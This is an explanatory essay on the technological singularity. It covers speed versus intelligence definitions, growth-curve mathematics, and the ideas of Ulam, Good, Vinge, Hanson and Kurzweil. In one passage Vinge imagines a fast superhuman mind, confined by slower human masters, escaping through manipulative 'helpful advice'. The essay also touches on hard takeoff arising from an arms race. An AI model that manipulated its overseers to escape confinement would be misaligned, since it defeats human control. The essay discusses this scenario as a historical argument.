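# The technological singularity as a rate of change, and the objection that this misses the point

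## Rates, levels and the mathematical idea of a singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point or period when technology would transform human life so deeply that past experience would give little guidance about what came next. Writers on technology borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics in the second half of the twentieth century, but never agreed on its meaning. Sandberg (2009) listed nine meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and observed that many authors use several at once.

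The main disagreement is over whether speed or intelligence defines a singularity. On the speed definition, a singularity is technological change becoming extremely fast. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil introduced it as a future period when "the pace of technological change will be so rapid" that it irreversibly transforms human life (quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*). On the intelligence definition, a singularity is the creation of minds more intelligent than humans, whatever the pace of change before it. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge also began with the acceleration of progress in *Technological Singularity* (1993), but he identified the "precise cause" of the coming change as the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence.

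One question separates the two. Suppose progress became a hundred times faster, so that each year brought as much new technology as the whole of the last century, while no mind anywhere exceeded the human. Would that be a singularity? Under the speed definition it would, provided that a hundredfold counts as extremely fast. Under the intelligence definition it would not, however bewildering life became. The case is at least conceivable: a much larger number of researchers might bring it about, or machines of ordinary human ability that run faster than brains. (The second route keeps to the terms of the question only if speed alone does not make a mind more intelligent, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, stipulates and others might dispute.)

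Sandberg's "linear takeover" model illustrates the opposite case. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If humans are at 100 on some scale and machines start at 1 and gain one point a year, machines draw level after 99 years and then pass humans. That crossing is a singularity under the intelligence definition, even though nothing in the model has sped up.

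### Level, rate of change, growth rate

People often confuse three quantities. The level is how much of something there is at a given moment. The rate of change is how much the level changes in a given time. The growth rate is the rate of change divided by the level, usually expressed as a percentage. A town of 1,000 people that gains 20 a year has a growth rate of 2 per cent. If it still gains 20 a year when it has 2,000 people, its rate of change is the same but its growth rate has fallen to 1 per cent.

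"Technology is accelerating" has at least two readings. It can mean that the yearly additions are getting bigger or that the percentage growth rate is rising. At a constant growth rate, only the first is true, because each addition is the same percentage of a bigger total. The intelligence definition of the singularity concerns a level, the point at which some mind surpasses human intelligence, while the speed definition concerns a rate.

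A lasting jump in the growth rate also differs from a growth rate that keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek distinguish the two in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of economic models. Their example of a lasting jump is the Industrial Revolution, which took global growth from near zero to over 2 per cent a year. A hundredfold jump from there would mean growth of 200 per cent a year. Output would triple every year, but the growth rate would stay constant.

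### Three curves that begin alike

A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at constant intervals. In double exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises exponentially. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling times shrink so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

The table shows one example of each. All three start at 1 and reach 2 in year 20. If t is the number of years, the exponential is y = 2^(t/20), the double exponential is y = 2^(2^(t/20) − 1), and the hyperbola is y = 1/(1 − t/40).

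| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 2.83 | 3.55 | 4 |
| 35 | 3.36 | 5.15 | 8 |
| 39 | 3.86 | 7.28 | 40 |
| 40 | 4 | 8 | no value |
| 60 | 8 | 128 | −2 |

The hyperbola doubles in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5, then in two and a half. Each doubling uses up half the time that remains before year 40, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. The hyperbola's growth rate is 2.5 per cent at the start, 5 per cent in year 20, 10 per cent in year 30 and 20 per cent in year 35. *Financial bubbles* (2014) describes the same process in a population that first doubles in 34.65 years and whose growth rate doubles each time the population does. The doubling times add up to 69.3 years, so the process cannot continue beyond then.

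At year 10, the curve that will reach infinity in thirty years is slightly below the plain exponential and matches the double exponential to two decimal places. Early data are therefore a poor guide to which curve growth is following.

The exponential also has no special date, which is a problem for anyone who wants to define a singularity by speed. The level doubles every twenty years, and a chart of any forty years has the same shape as a chart of any other forty once the vertical axis is rescaled. Change does eventually become extremely fast in absolute terms, but someone has to decide how fast is extreme. The double exponential, the steepest curve Kurzweil uses, has no built-in date either.

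### What makes a curve blow up

The difference lies in how strongly the level feeds back into its own growth. If y is the level, its rate of change can be written as g × y^φ, where g is a constant and the exponent φ measures the feedback. If φ is 1, the growth rate stays constant and the result is exponential. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as the level rises. If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises with the level and y reaches infinity at a finite date. The hyperbola in the table has φ = 2 and g = 1/40, so its yearly gain is y²/40.

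Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any φ above 1, however slightly, leads to a blow-up in finite time. A small excess only delays it. If the quantity again starts at 1 and grows at first by 2.5 per cent a year, but φ is 1.1, the blow-up comes in year 400 instead of year 40.

The roboticist Hans Moravec explored the narrow range between the exponential and these power laws, in calculations that Sandberg reports. If the growth rate is 1 + log y, the result is a double exponential, which is finite at every date. If it is 1 + (log y)², the result becomes infinite at a finite date. Both growth rates equal 1 when y is 1, and they are roughly 8 and 49 when y reaches 1,000. Whether a model of technology has a singularity can thus depend on the exact form of a feedback that nobody has measured with nearly enough precision.

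In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two types of growth explosion. In Type I, growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every date, while in Type II, output becomes infinite in finite time. They read Kurzweil as expecting Type I and Vinge as expecting Type II. Their reading of Vinge is a guess because, as Sandberg notes, his essay contains no quantitative model.

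### Singularities in mathematics and in black holes

In mathematics, a singularity of a function is a point where the function is undefined or stops behaving regularly. The hyperbola has one at t = 40, where its formula involves division by zero. The exponential and the double exponential have a value for every date, so they have no singularity, however steep they become.

A rate of change can become infinite while the level stays finite. Johansen and Sornette give an equation whose solution rises no higher than about 2.72 but is rising infinitely fast at the moment it reaches that value.

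Physicists use "singularity" for a breakdown in spacetime. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the most widely accepted criterion is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) calls path incompleteness: a possible path of a particle or observer through spacetime ends after a finite time and cannot be extended. Along such a path near the centre of a standard black hole, measures of the curvature of spacetime also grow without bound. However, no kind of curvature blow-up that physicists can define is either necessary or sufficient for an incomplete path.

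The hyperbola resembles such a path in that its solution ends at year 40 and has no continuation. Whether one reaches that end depends on the clock, though, since someone who counted time in doublings would always have another doubling ahead. The same encyclopedia entry makes a similar point about the Big Bang, which is at time zero on the usual cosmic clock and at minus infinity on a logarithmic one.

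When a formula reaches infinity, it may have broken down or it may describe something real. Many physicists think that singularities show where general relativity breaks down, though others accept them as a real feature of the universe. The case for a breakdown is much stronger for growth curves. An infinite population cannot live on a finite Earth, and long before year 40 something the equation leaves out, such as energy or the time an experiment takes, would start to matter. Johansen and Sornette write of singularities in general that "they are not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition". The model fails at year 40, but the equation does not show whether the world will undergo anything dramatic around then.

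Some economists go further and reject any growth model with a finite-time singularity, arguing that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this standard is too strict. A model can describe the past and the near future well without holding forever, as Newton's theory of gravity does despite having singularities of its own. He seems right, if only because the economists' rule would also count against exponential models. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and a quantity that depends on material resources cannot grow exponentially forever either.

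### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Chalmers defines it as a mind as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and he distinguishes it from a machine that is only more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" for a process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. As Chalmers lays out the reasoning, a machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same.

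The argument works only if intelligence can be compared across systems, which Chalmers admits is open to question. Intelligence can also keep rising without exploding. If the first machine improves on its makers by 10 per cent, the next on the first by 5 per cent, the next by 2.5 per cent and so on, every generation surpasses the last, but none is more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth dies away if each gain in capability is harder to achieve than the one before, and only increasing returns lead to a blow-up.

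Chalmers contrasts the intelligence explosion with a "speed explosion". Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and machines of human ability take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the whole infinite series four years. Speed grows hyperbolically in calendar time, but each doubling still takes two years in the machines' accelerated time.

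Either explosion could happen without the other. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last but no faster, and each takes two calendar years to build, intelligence doubles about every fourteen and a half years. This is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, but it is slower than the growth of many technologies. If each generation is also twice as fast as the last, and so builds its successor in half the time, ten generations pass in just under four years. The machines are then about 2.6 times as intelligent and 1,024 times as fast.

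More recent usage increasingly emphasises speed. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* applies the term to rapid and accelerating AI progress that AI itself drives, through improvements in software, chip technology or chip production.

### Acceleration, unpredictability and being surpassed

Arguments about the singularity often conflate the claims that change is accelerating, that the future will become unpredictable, and that machines will surpass us. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), attributed each claim to a different school of thought.

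Acceleration, superhuman machines and unpredictability do not always occur together. Acceleration can be perfectly predictable. If we know that a quantity doubles every twenty years, we can predict that it will be eight times as large in sixty. Machines can surpass humans while improving at a constant rate, as in the linear takeover. The future can also become unpredictable without acceleration or superhuman machines. Sandberg describes a market model in which price and quantity adjust to each other in steps. For some supply and demand curves, a small error in the estimate of today's state grows exponentially, so forecasts beyond a certain horizon are worthless, even though the model includes no technology.

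A long historical record of inventions or economic output can show whether growth has been exponential or faster. People who find acceleration in such a record often offer it as support for the other claims about the singularity too. Sandberg thinks such data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a limit to prediction. Whether growth up to now has been steep or flat, machines might pass the human level next year or never.

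## From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's essay, 1958 to 1998

The earliest known mention of a coming "singularity" in human affairs concerned acceleration. It appears in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician and computing pioneer who had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live, which made history seem to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The passage does not mention intelligent machines.

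Later writers usually credit von Neumann with the word "singularity", but Ulam's sentence does not quite establish that. Ulam does not date the conversation or quote anyone, and he does not make clear which of the two men used the word. A single sentence in an obituary is also too little to reconstruct a theory from. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft of the obituary as "written in haste".

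"Essential singularity" has an exact meaning that both mathematicians knew. The hyperbola discussed above has a pole at year 40, a point where the function's values go to infinity. Near an essential singularity, by contrast, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number, however small the region around the point. The function e^(1/z) behaves this way near z = 0. If Ulam intended the technical sense, he was describing a point near which almost anything might happen, which is closer to unpredictability than to infinite speed. But he may have meant only "fundamental".

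A page later, Ulam used another mathematical metaphor, writing that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", a method for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. The method cannot extend a function to a singularity, so the two metaphors fit together, whether or not Ulam planned it.

### Good's machine and Solomonoff's dates

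Good argued that a break in history would come, without assuming anything about acceleration. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he inferred that there would be an intelligence explosion. He did not call this a singularity. He had developed the idea in talks in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a footnote reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

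Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by its level of intellectual ability, without reference to speed. He already credited machines with greater speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and humans with more imagination. The machines of the 1960s were fast, but nobody thought they were ultraintelligent. Good believed that people would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both to build an ultraintelligent machine, and he devoted much of the work to how the brain might store memory and meaning.

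The definition also contains much of the argument. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity must surpass them at designing machines, so the doubtful step is whether anyone can build it. Even if someone can, the argument has a gap. Good compared his machine with any single person, but teams design computers, and a machine could outdo every engineer individually and still be worse at the job than a few thousand of them working together.

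Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He called it the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People often omit that condition when they quote him.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, put dates on the process in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). His milestones run from the Dartmouth summer study group of 1956 to machines far more capable than any single human. He expected a general theory of problem solving between 1986 and 2035. Self-improving machines required that theory and would follow 5 to 10 years later, between 1991 and 2045. Nearly all the width of that range comes from the theory, because Solomonoff had no trend from which to predict when someone would discover it.

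Ray Solomonoff used the term "infinity point" for the date at which growth would become infinite once machines joined the research. He assumed that computers improve faster as the research community grows, and that machines can count as members. More machines would then speed up improvement, which would lead to more machines. Chalmers's speed explosion is a later version of the same argument, and both fail if extra researchers, human or artificial, bring smaller and smaller gains.

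### Vinge before 1993

Vinge used Ulam's term "singularity" and attributed the change to the cause Good had proposed. In January 1983 he published a one-page piece in the popular science magazine *Omni*, predicting that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He compared the transition to the centre of a black hole because we could not understand the world beyond it. In his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, travellers who have jumped forward in time inside stasis fields find an Earth without people. They argue over whether humanity was killed or passed through a singularity, but cannot tell from what remains.

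Neither work depends on a quantity going to infinity. Vinge explained in 1998 that he took the term from general relativity and mathematics to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description must replace it. He thought the word's greatest weakness was its suggestion that something becomes infinite, "which I certainly did not mean".

Vinge had met the problem as a fiction writer. In his 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!", experimenters raise the chimpanzee hero to human intelligence. A human author can write such a character, but one more intelligent than humans is harder to write. Vinge later recalled that science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but by the 1980s their own extrapolations put it in the near future.

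### The argument of the 1993 essay

Vinge gave the fullest version of his case at a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, begins from the acceleration of technology but, as noted above, finds the cause of the coming change in greater-than-human intelligence. He names four ways in which it might arise:

- computers that "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent;
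- large computer networks that, together with their users, do the same;
- interfaces so intimate that a person and a computer amount to one superhuman intelligence;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge turns next to computer hardware, but only to estimate when the event will happen. All the routes except the biological one depend largely on better hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades. Largely because of that trend, he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising it in thirty years for the last thirty years, so Vinge gave a fixed window: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." As of October 2026, about four years of that window remain.

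A hardware trend can predict when machines will match human intelligence only if we know how much hardware a mind needs, and in 1993 estimates of that differed enormously. Vinge describes a workshop held in August 1992 at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. Most participants thought that hardware to match the brain was ten to forty years away. A minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the first gap would close after 20 years, in 2012, and the second after 66 years, in 2058. Vinge also expected the software to be tricky and take many false starts, so machines would probably not become self-aware until their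 hardware was well beyond the brain's.

Vinge argues that progress will be much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and that it will probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He supports this with an analogy to evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because a variation is tested only by whether the animals that carry it live or die. Humans can imagine what would happen and discard bad ideas without trying them, which solves many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap between themselves and humans as wide as the one between humans and other animals.

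The analogy is weaker than it looks because it compares two different kinds of change. Humans outpaced natural selection by trying things out in thought, which was a new ability. The machines Vinge describes in this passage have the same ability and use it faster. The analogy gives some reason to expect fast thinkers to speed up progress, but little indication of what better thinkers would add. It also leaves out the experiments that thought cannot replace.

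Vinge introduces the word "singularity" only after all this. He applies it to the arrival of superhuman intelligence because that is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He therefore chose the name for the event's unpredictability, and treats speed as a consequence of the event. If hardware had improved at half the rate, he would have predicted later dates but could have kept the same definition.

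The essay also treats acceleration as a symptom of the approaching singularity. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, and ideas to spread faster and faster. When he began writing, a radical idea took decades to enter the general culture, and by 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months. He admitted that this might only mean he was losing his imagination with age, which is a fair worry about any impression of acceleration that rests on memory.

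### Progress without superhuman minds

During this argument, Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence but says that von Neumann, though he used the word "singularity", apparently had only "normal progress" in mind. Vinge regards "the superhumanity" as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he writes, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", an idea he takes from the biologist Gunther Stent's 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age*.

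The remark amounts to a prediction as well as a definition. Vinge describes what he would expect to see if superhuman intelligence turned out to be impossible, or much harder to achieve than he thought. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because each generation of chips would become too complex for people to design and they would have failed to automate the work. They would have some very powerful hardware but no way to improve it further. People would probably regard this as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress. According to Vinge, Stent himself said that the development of transhuman intelligence would invalidate his forecast.

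Vinge doubted that progress could last in the imaginary case where it becomes a hundred times faster while no mind exceeds the human. In his 1998 replies he agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that even nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom, would not produce a singularity without superintelligence, because the tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. If he is right, the imaginary case could only be a temporary burst, and the two definitions differ only on whether that burst counts as a singularity.

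Vinge's reason is a guess about complexity. He came closest to a formula with a rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" (Moore's law being the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip). Under this rule, the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of its hardware's effectiveness. Each thousandfold gain in hardware would therefore bring the same improvement in software, and if hardware doubled every two years, software would improve along a straight line. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and he conceded that he had no measure of a software system's effectiveness.

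Vinge wrote that a long run of failures in large software projects would favour the Counterpoint, and in a talk at the Accelerating Change conference he added a second sign, demand for hardware falling behind Moore's law (Vinge 2005). A turn from deterministic software engineering to looser, biological methods would point the other way, and ten or fifteen years after 1998 the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. Today's neural networks fit that description fairly well, since engineers train them instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. Hardware progress had not levelled off by 2010 either. Vinge (2010), speaking at an AI conference, judged that it was still on the track Moravec had plotted. These two developments don't show that superhuman intelligence is on its way, but they count against one of the ways it might have failed to arrive.

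### Fast minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence while arguing about whether people could keep such a machine locked up. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that they could confine it physically, or bind it by rules, and use its results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that ten years for the prisoner would be a little over five minutes for them. Over a period of years, he argues, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

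Vinge uses the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that thinks as a human does, only faster. He expects such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, it would experience about 19,000 years in a single week.

"Strong superhumanity" is a better mind, not merely a faster one. Vinge admits that he cannot say precisely what it would be like, but he illustrates the difference by imagining a dog whose mind runs at very high speed. He asks whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would ever add up to a human insight. The dog would have plenty of time but would lack whatever allows a human to do algebra. He adds that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it fast.

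The example is persuasive about dogs. It shows that speed cannot make up for every deficiency, which is a problem for anyone who measures intelligence by operations per second. But it does not show that any mind stands to humans as humans stand to dogs. Humans write things down, teach one another and build instruments, so a thousand years of human thought adds up in a way that a thousand years of canine thought does not. (Bostrom later divided superintelligence into more forms than Vinge's two.)

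Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak kind, and that the strong kind was a better guide to life after the singularity. The strong minds he imagines communicate far faster than speech or writing allows. They can copy and merge parts of themselves, and a single self can grow or shrink to suit the problem. He argues that our ideas of good and evil presuppose separate, stable minds that exchange little information. This is a more specific reason for unpredictability than high speed, because a society of very fast humans might be exhausting to follow but would still be made up of a kind of mind we know.

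Yet Vinge counted weak superhumanity as superhuman too. In September 1998 he wrote that uploads, copies of human minds that run on computers, would in their most conservative form give only weak superhumanity. The uploads would not become much greater within themselves, but to the outside world "a form of superhumanity would exist". For Vinge, then, a large enough increase in the speed of thought can be an increase in intelligence, whereas Chalmers stipulated the opposite. The speed and intelligence definitions are hardest to separate for such uploads, because a population of fast human-like minds would both accelerate technology and surpass us in Vinge's weak sense.

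### The exchange of 1998

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it. To get Vinge's version examined on its own, he invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Two weeks of open discussion followed in September on the email list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology.

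Bostrom distinguished superintelligence, unpredictability and "verticality", meaning progress so fast that its graph looks vertical, and asked Vinge which of them belonged to the definition of the singularity. Vinge reduced his position to two claims. The creation of superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In his most explicit statement about the role of speed, he called verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence.

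The fiercest dispute was over whether anyone could predict what would follow the singularity. Vinge had compared humans faced with superhuman minds to goldfish faced with humans. Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot reason abstractly about anything. Humans can, he argued, so they should be able to understand the general nature of a more capable mind, if only slowly. Bostrom added that people would create these minds and could influence what they valued, so the creators' aims might help predict what followed. He also pointed out that if the outcome were completely unpredictable, nobody would have any reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could tell which present actions would help.

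The goldfish comparison may overstate how ignorant we would be. In the emails of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney noted that a butterfly has no idea what a human is thinking, but it flees from large animals, which amounts to a correct prediction about some humans. Lice and cockroaches thrive around people with equally crude models. Humans might likewise predict a few simple things about far greater minds and miss everything else. Finney's point does not contradict Vinge's, but it shows that we can know something useful about a creature even when much about it is unknowable.

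Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He said his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect. The superhuman would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, because it would coordinate vast amounts of information outside its conscious thought. Vinge was prepared to defend only the mild claim that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different and less knowable. Hanson accepted this in his post *Singularity* (1998) and turned to the question of timing.

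Vinge's mild claim, that progress will become qualitatively less understandable than the advances of the past, is much easier to believe because it commits him to much less. He gave no measure of how understandable a form of progress is, so it is hard to see what observation would refute him. A medieval farmer would presumably also have found the twentieth century qualitatively less understandable than earlier advances.

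Vinge argued that we are building devices that run simulations faster than our brains can, and that the speedup will look vertical compared with human history. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster, and he saw two problems. From a hundred thousand years ago until about a century ago, growth sped up greatly although the processors, human brains, ran no faster. Over the last century, computers became enormously faster, but the rate of progress did not increase much. Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total thinking power to matter, but that they would dominate it within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then, the current rate of growth in computing would give a doubling time of perhaps two years, or growth of about 41 per cent a year. That would astonish any economist, but he was not sure that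 it was fast enough for Vinge.

Hanson also attacked Yudkowsky's argument for explosive growth, the most explicit one then available. In it, faster computers design their successors sooner, a loop that Chalmers later used. Hanson asked why, if doubling times shrink as research effort grows, they had not shrunk over the previous half-century, when far more people went to work on hardware. Nobody would expect the doubling time to halve if the number of researchers doubled next year. Hanson asked whether anyone had figures and supplied none, but his objection challenges the assumption that doubling times shrink, on which the prediction of infinite growth depends.

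Yudkowsky mostly conceded the point. He had meant the loop as an illustration of positive feedback, and he agreed that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He thought his own model was too pessimistic, since it included faster thought but left out better thought. That defence is weaker than it seems, because Hanson had said in the same discussion that he could not tell how improvements in "quality" were supposed to scale. A model with an unknown factor cannot be used to predict a date or a rate.

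Two other contributors questioned whether there would be an event at all. One of them, Michael Lorrey, suggested that people who enhance their own minds will see further as they go, so the singularity will always lie ahead of them, like a horizon. Vinge agreed that an enhanced person would see it that way. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change about as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, too great for ordinary adaptability to handle. He also doubted that someone who went through such a change would still be the same person. He wrote that one can say an embryo is merely enhanced until it becomes a child, but that the horizon does not seem the right image for what happens to it.

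Damien Sullivan thought that the singularity might already have happened. He noted that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and that the head of a company bases decisions on more prior thinking than any individual could do. Firms and markets have superhuman abilities even though no superhuman consciousness directs them. This is a problem for the intelligence definition. Vinge himself counted a network together with its users as a possible superhuman entity, and in 2005 he called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If that is enough, humanity has already crossed the threshold without noticing. Vinge needs a further condition, perhaps that the new mind is a single agent or that it can build better minds, but he never settled on one.

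By 16 September Hanson had given up, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhumans would arrive and how fast things would change afterwards, but these were not part of his concept and he would not defend them in detail. Hanson meant this as a criticism, and it was a fair comment on the quality of the debate. It also accurately describes a definition based on intelligence, which does not specify how fast change must be.

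### Soft and hard takeoff

During the same discussion Vinge ranked the possibilities in the order he would bet on them, though he called it foolish to bet at all. His first choice was a "very hard takeoff", in which vast numbers of small networked devices together become superhuman almost at once. His second was that no singularity happens, because people fail to manage the complexity of software. Tied for third were the gradual amplification of human intelligence and a gentle merging of humanity and its machines into one larger organism.

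In the 2005 talk, Vinge defined a soft takeoff as a transition that lasts years, and people might not agree on when it began or ended. He cited Kurzweil and Moravec as proponents of this view. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. Both count as the singularity, so the length of the transition is an empirical question, and an observer who saw only modest acceleration over ten years could still have lived through one.

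Vinge cared about the speed of the transition for practical reasons. He found it hard to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, which would resemble a natural disaster more than a social change and might well be impossible to plan for. It could come as a side effect of an innocent experiment or at the climax of an arms race. In 1998 he had imagined two states that both believe final victory belongs to whoever builds a superintelligence first, spying on each other with ever better technology and taking very large risks in the last hours. A soft takeoff would leave time to react. To make one more likely, he favoured public research on intelligence amplification, which might not slow the transition but could let people keep up with it and have some say in what happened.

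In the 2010 talk, Vinge made a similar contrast between abrupt and gradual amplification of human intelligence, though he did not use the terms "soft" and "hard". Many people regarded amplification as the safe path, reasoning that someone who is becoming more intelligent can follow events as they unfold. Vinge thought extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it happened abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded". He kept to his window of 2005 to 2030.

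Vinge used to compare the singularity to the rise of humans among the animals, in which one kind of mind left the rest behind. By 2010 he thought the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago, might be a closer precedent. That took millions of years, but he thought the coming era could produce as much variety in decades, depending on whether the first new minds left room for others.

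## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, 1999 to 2005

Ray Kurzweil saw the Cambrian explosion as one episode in an acceleration that began with the first living cells and continues in today's computers. He stated this as a law in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, as the inverse of his "Law of Time and Chaos". In the extract in *Law of Accelerating Returns*, he writes that time "exponentially speeds up" as order exponentially increases, meaning that the intervals between important events get shorter. He uses "order" as a measure of how well information fits a purpose, which in evolution is survival.

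A law of growing order seems to conflict with physics, because disorder tends to increase in a closed system. Kurzweil answered in a short statement for the website Edge that evolution is not a closed system. He argued that it draws its variety from the disorder around it and keeps the variations that add to order. He thought that even the large asteroids that have hit the Earth eventually increased the order evolution produced. This answers the objection from physics, but it also makes the law hard to refute, since any catastrophe can be counted as a temporary setback.

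### Tools, resources and S-curves

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies more capable methods for the next. DNA made evolution's "experiments" faster and more powerful, and computer-aided design lets engineers develop the next generation of computers sooner. Kurzweil concluded that progress speeds up further progress, so its rate grows exponentially.

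As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, and this second loop raises the growth rate itself. In the 1940s the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects. By 2005 its revenue was more than a trillion dollars a year, according to *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*.

The last step in Kurzweil's argument is that when one paradigm reaches its limits, another takes over. He uses "paradigm" for a particular approach to a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip. Performance under each paradigm follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then very fast, and then leveling off. He counted five paradigms in computing, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the fifth, and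 in 2001 he expected it to end by 2019 at the latest. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

A series of S-curves does not have to add up to an exponential. If every paradigm lasts twenty years and multiplies performance by a thousand, the series grows exponentially. But if successive twenty-year paradigms multiply performance by 1,000, 100 and 10, the growth rate falls, and if each paradigm achieves the same gain in less time than the last, the growth rate rises. The law therefore holds only if each new paradigm arrives on time and can raise performance enough. Kurzweil gave part of a reason on Edge: the pressure to create the next paradigm grows when people see the current one coming to an end. That explains why people look for a replacement, but not why they should find one before the old method stalls.

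Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to the whole history of life. The first steps, such as primitive cells, took billions of years, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* developed in hundreds of thousands. Early technologies such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By AD 1000 a paradigm shift took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. Kurzweil picked these events himself, though he argued in 2005 that other people's lists show the same pattern.

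### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil concluded from this history that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling about every ten years. His best-known calculation, based on that rate, was that the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, instead of a hundred.

The exact figure depends on how one counts the progress within each decade. If the rate is one year of progress per calendar year in 2000 and doubles every decade, it reaches 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. Counting every year of a decade at the decade's final rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. Using the opening rate gives half that. Because the rate climbs throughout each decade, the correct total is the area under the curve, which is (10/ln 2) × (1,024 − 1), or about 14,760 years.

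| Rate applied to each decade | Years of progress, 2000–2100 | 2000–2025 | 1900–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening rate | 10,230 | 50 | 10 |
| Continuously rising rate | 14,760 | 67 | 14 |
| Closing rate | 20,460 | 100 | 20 |

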